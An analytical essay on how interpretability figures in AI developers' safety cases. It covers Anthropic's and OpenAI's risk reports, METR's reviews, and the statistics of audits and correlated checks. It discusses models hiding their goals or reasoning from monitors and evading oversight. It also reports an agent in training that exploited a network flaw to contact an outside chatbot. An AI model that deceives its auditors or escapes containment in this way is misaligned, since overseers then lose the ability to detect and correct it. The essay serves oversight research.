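Anthropic's first attempt at a real safety case barely used interpretability. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed whether Claude Opus 4 might contribute to a catastrophe through its own harmful actions. The assessment was practice for more capable models. They called it a risk report because it described the existing risk and didn't argue that the risk met a standard set in advance. They judged the risk "very low, but not completely negligible", and couldn't agree on a precise probability.

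Their argument had three main claims:

- Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks, even when someone told it to.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

For the claim about goals, the researchers used more than a dozen kinds of behavioural test and hundreds of hours of human interaction. Anthropic (2025) states in the full report that it did not use interpretability or other tools for examining internals "in any significant way". It relied instead on the model's inability to deceive. In one test, Opus 4 had to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, but when it reasoned in writing, it could not avoid mentioning the task. A model that bad at hiding a task probably didn't pass all the other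 tests by deception.

This argument is sensible, but it weakens as models improve. Anthropic expected that near-future models might be able to subvert many of its assessments, and that internal tools could then offer firmer assurance. It also wrote that it would have wanted more internal evidence about Opus 4 if it hadn't already released broadly similar models. So in the pilot, interpretability was mainly something the company hoped to use later.

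METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and an internal Anthropic team reviewed the pilot. Both agreed with the assessment of the risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Anthropic's training had put some pressure on the model, probably discouraging it from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning. Internal miscommunication about this came to light only when METR asked. The discovery mattered because written reasoning was one of the report's main sources of evidence.

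In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, Mowshowitz notes that the company had exposed written reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". Anthropic said it had moved away from this practice in newer models. The past exposure makes independent evidence from inside the model more valuable, but not more accurate.

In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) discussed a safety case that took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. He said that working on real deployments revealed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed. He also found the usual division of safety arguments into capability, alignment and control inadequate even for current models.

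### The 2026 risk reports

Interpretability had a larger role in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, on Claude Opus 4.6, but still not a central one. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes its four claims about dangerous goals:

1. Anthropic's training practices were relatively unlikely to produce them.
2. An assessment that included interpretability found no evidence of them.
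3. The model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from such an assessment.
4. The model had limited ability to reason without writing or to act on its own.

Internal tools supported claim 2 directly. They also supported claim 3, because researchers used them to check that evaluation awareness wasn't distorting the tests. But Anthropic listed its "exploratory interpretability investigations" as one of seven topics under claim 3, and the word "exploratory" suggests that it gave them limited weight.

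Mowshowitz thought the case depended mostly on claims 3 and 4. A model that could hide dangerous goals would also produce a clean assessment, so claim 2 is reassuring only if claim 3 is true. He found the argument convincing for Opus 4.6 but doubted it would work for long. He also objected to Anthropic's general standard, which requires a "strong argument" that a model is safe, because the company itself decides whether its argument is strong.

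The August 2026 report, which covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, is much more elaborate. In it, Anthropic divides its misalignment case into eight claims, none of them specifically about interpretability. The most important is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight intentionally. Several later claims rely on the lack of observed misalignment as evidence that there was little of it, which is sound only if the models couldn't have hidden it.

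The report is least reassuring about unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behaviour almost everywhere. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that either model had a severe form of this, but if one did, it thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. A reliable audit of the model's internals would be most valuable here, because so much depends on the problem not existing. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes.

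METR reviewed this part of the report too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and that the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's review. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

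METR had far more access, including extensive non-public data, when it separately reviewed the section on automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Access matters even more for interpretability, because a reviewer who reads that an NLA found no hidden motive can't check the finding without the model's activations, or at least the NLA's descriptions and error rates.

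### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI bases its safety argument more on containment. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes four layers of protection: training models to behave as intended, isolating them, blocking dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. Interpretability isn't one of them. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, OpenAI says it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring at that stage.

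Isolating a model has an advantage over auditing its goals, because a developer can attack the isolation and measure what happens. OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out. It also learned from a real failure on 20 September, when an agent in training exploited a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI says it can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A reviewer can use these numbers to assess the isolation, though they don't show that the models are trustworthy.

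Isolation becomes less useful once OpenAI's own staff start using a model, because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI then relies more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. Before giving staff access, the company tests the model's behaviour and how easy it is to monitor. For example, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. The safety case therefore depends partly on what the model writes, which interpretability tools might help check.

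Outside assessors may add some of that evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published two days earlier, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first groups to work inside the company. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, so its involvement could give evidence from model internals a larger role.

### What a clean audit is worth

How much a clean audit should reassure anyone depends on how often the audit would have found a flaw if there was one. Imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 have a dangerous flaw. An audit wrongly raises an alarm on 10% of the 900 sound models, so 810 sound models pass. If it catches a share $c$ of the flawed ones, the chance that a model with a clean result is flawed is

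$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{0.1\,(1-c)}{0.1\,(1-c) + 0.9 \times 0.9}.$$

| Share of flaws caught | Flawed models that pass | Chance of a flaw after a clean result | Chance of a flaw after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 70 | 8.0% | 25% |
| 70% | 30 | 3.6% | 44% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 51% |

An audit that catches 10% of flawed models is worthless here, because it also flags 10% of sound ones. If it catches 30% instead, a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw only from 10% to 8%, but an alarm raises it to 25%. This is a good reason to use interpretability tools before a release, even though nobody should treat a clean result as proof of safety.

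For comparison, agents with an NLA found the hidden motive in at most 15% of attempts when they didn't have the training data. If that rate applied here, a clean result would lower the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 9.5%.

Nobody knows what share of natural flaws an audit catches. The chance that a model has a flaw after a clean result is 8% if the audit catches 30% of flaws and 0.6% if it catches 95%. If a developer thinks the two rates are equally likely, the chance is 4.4%, and more than 90% of that risk comes from the possibility that the audit catches only 30%. The developer might therefore learn more from testing the audit than from running it again on the same model.

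The obvious way to test how reliably a method catches flaws is to plant some, but this takes many trials. Some of the assurance in the 2025 pilot came from two exercises in which Anthropic's methods had caught planted misbehaviour. A method that catches only half of such flaws would succeed in both exercises a quarter of the time. To be 95% confident that a method catches at least 95% of flaws, researchers would need about 59 successes in a row, and the planted flaws would have to resemble natural ones. AuditBench has nearly enough models, at 56, but the best tool tested on it succeeded in only 58% of runs.

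Anthropic's search for security incidents shows the risk of not knowing what share of incidents a search catches. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. It later realised that an automated search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found all four incidents again but no others as serious. A search that catches only half of such incidents would find all four only one time in sixteen, so this result is considerably more reassuring than the first scan.

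### Checks that fail together

Adding a second check helps a lot if it catches flaws that the first one misses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are flawed, and a behavioural test and an internal audit each catch 70% of the flawed models and raise false alarms on 10% of the sound ones. If their errors are independent, nine flawed models and 729 sound ones pass both checks, so a model that passes both has a 1.2% chance of being flawed. With the behavioural test alone, a model that passes has a 3.6% chance of being flawed.

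If the audit catches only 10 of the 30 flawed models that the behavioural test missed, instead of 21, the chance of a flaw after two clean results is 2.7%. If it catches none of them, the chance stays at about 4%, and a developer who assumed the two tests were independent would think the risk was less than a third of its true size.

Behavioural tests and internal audits can easily fail together, because both depend on running the model on suitable inputs. The checks on Mythos 5 failed partly because none of them included a realistic hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Both could also miss a new kind of deception if researchers build their probes from the same examples of deception as their behavioural tests.

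White-box methods are most valuable when they fail for different reasons, as they did in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment. To show that two methods complement each other in general, researchers would have to run both on the same flawed models and count how many each catches that the other misses, because that number can't be calculated from separate catch rates.

### The dispute over portfolios

Nanda doubts that any current method can be highly reliable against superintelligence, so he wants to combine imperfect methods that make different errors. Even for the less capable systems that come first, he probably wouldn't choose interpretability first, because reading a model's written reasoning looked easier. He also suggested questioning many copies of a model to look for inconsistencies, and setting traps that tempt it to reveal its intentions.

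Amodei puts more weight on internal evidence because he thinks outward behaviour can't settle whether a model is deceptive. He compares testing for deceit by interacting with a model to asking people whether they are terrorists, which can tell you something but is obviously unreliable. He expected that "brain scans" would probably become a key part of testing the most capable models before release, alongside other methods. He described developers using scans together with training, much as doctors use an MRI before and after treatment.

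The terrorist comparison holds for direct questions but not for behavioural testing in general. Police do catch terrorists by watching suspects who think they are unobserved, and a good behavioural test is designed to create the same conditions. But Amodei is right that this gets harder as models become better at recognising tests. That difficulty doesn't show that internal methods work, because they could be necessary for finding out whether a model is deceptive and still not be good enough.

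Written reasoning might not be available either. One researcher in AI control agreed with most of Nanda's argument but thought the most dangerous models might reason in a form people can't read. He also doubted that evidence from inside a model would convince anyone else that the model was deceptive. This is a serious problem for a safety case, which has to persuade people who didn't run the tests. A regulator can understand a transcript of a model stealing a password much more easily than an unusual pattern of activations.

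How much this dispute matters depends on what the developer claims. A developer who claims only that a model can't leave an isolated environment doesn't need to know whether it is honest. Claiming that the same model can safely run much of a company's research requires far more evidence about its goals, and Amodei's objection then applies fully. For now, a portfolio is the only defensible way to support such a claim with interpretability, because no internal method has a known catch rate, which it would need to serve as the only proof. But relying on a portfolio requires evidence that its parts fail independently, and nobody has published much of that.

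### Relying on future progress

A safety case can rely on what a method has already done. If researchers have shown that a probe catches 90% of one kind of misuse at a known false-alarm rate, a developer can count on roughly that performance in similar conditions. Relying on an advance that is only expected is quite different. A developer would do this by training a more dangerous model now because it expects a reliable audit of the model's internals to exist by release.

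The forecasting record gives little support for the second kind of reliance. Many forecasts had no clear test, so there is no good estimate of how late interpretability advances usually are. Anthropic retired its most specific interpretability goal 18 days after the target date. Google DeepMind's team was wrong about how well SAE probes would handle unfamiliar data, although its members knew the field as well as anyone. Pessimists made mistakes too, but an unexpected success with a different method may not help a safety case that needs one particular method by a certain date.

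The timing is also unfavourable, because forecasts of AI capabilities have recently held up much better than forecasts of interpretability. If a plan depends on both, the dangerous model could arrive on schedule before the audit is ready. Amodei saw this risk, and his own dates put a reliable "MRI" three to nine years after extremely powerful AI. He hoped that export controls on chips could give democracies a lead of one or two years and that they could use part of it for interpretability, but even two full years would be shorter than the smallest gap.

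Developers can still plan for better interpretability without counting on it. They could make a release conditional on a demonstrated result, such as an audit that finds at least 90% of a varied set of planted flaws with few false alarms, and that an outside team can repeat. If the method weren't ready in time, the developer would have to delay the release or make another argument that didn't depend on it. Mowshowitz complains that version 3 of Anthropic's scaling policy sets no such condition for release. Under that policy, the company can miss an interpretability goal and release the model anyway.
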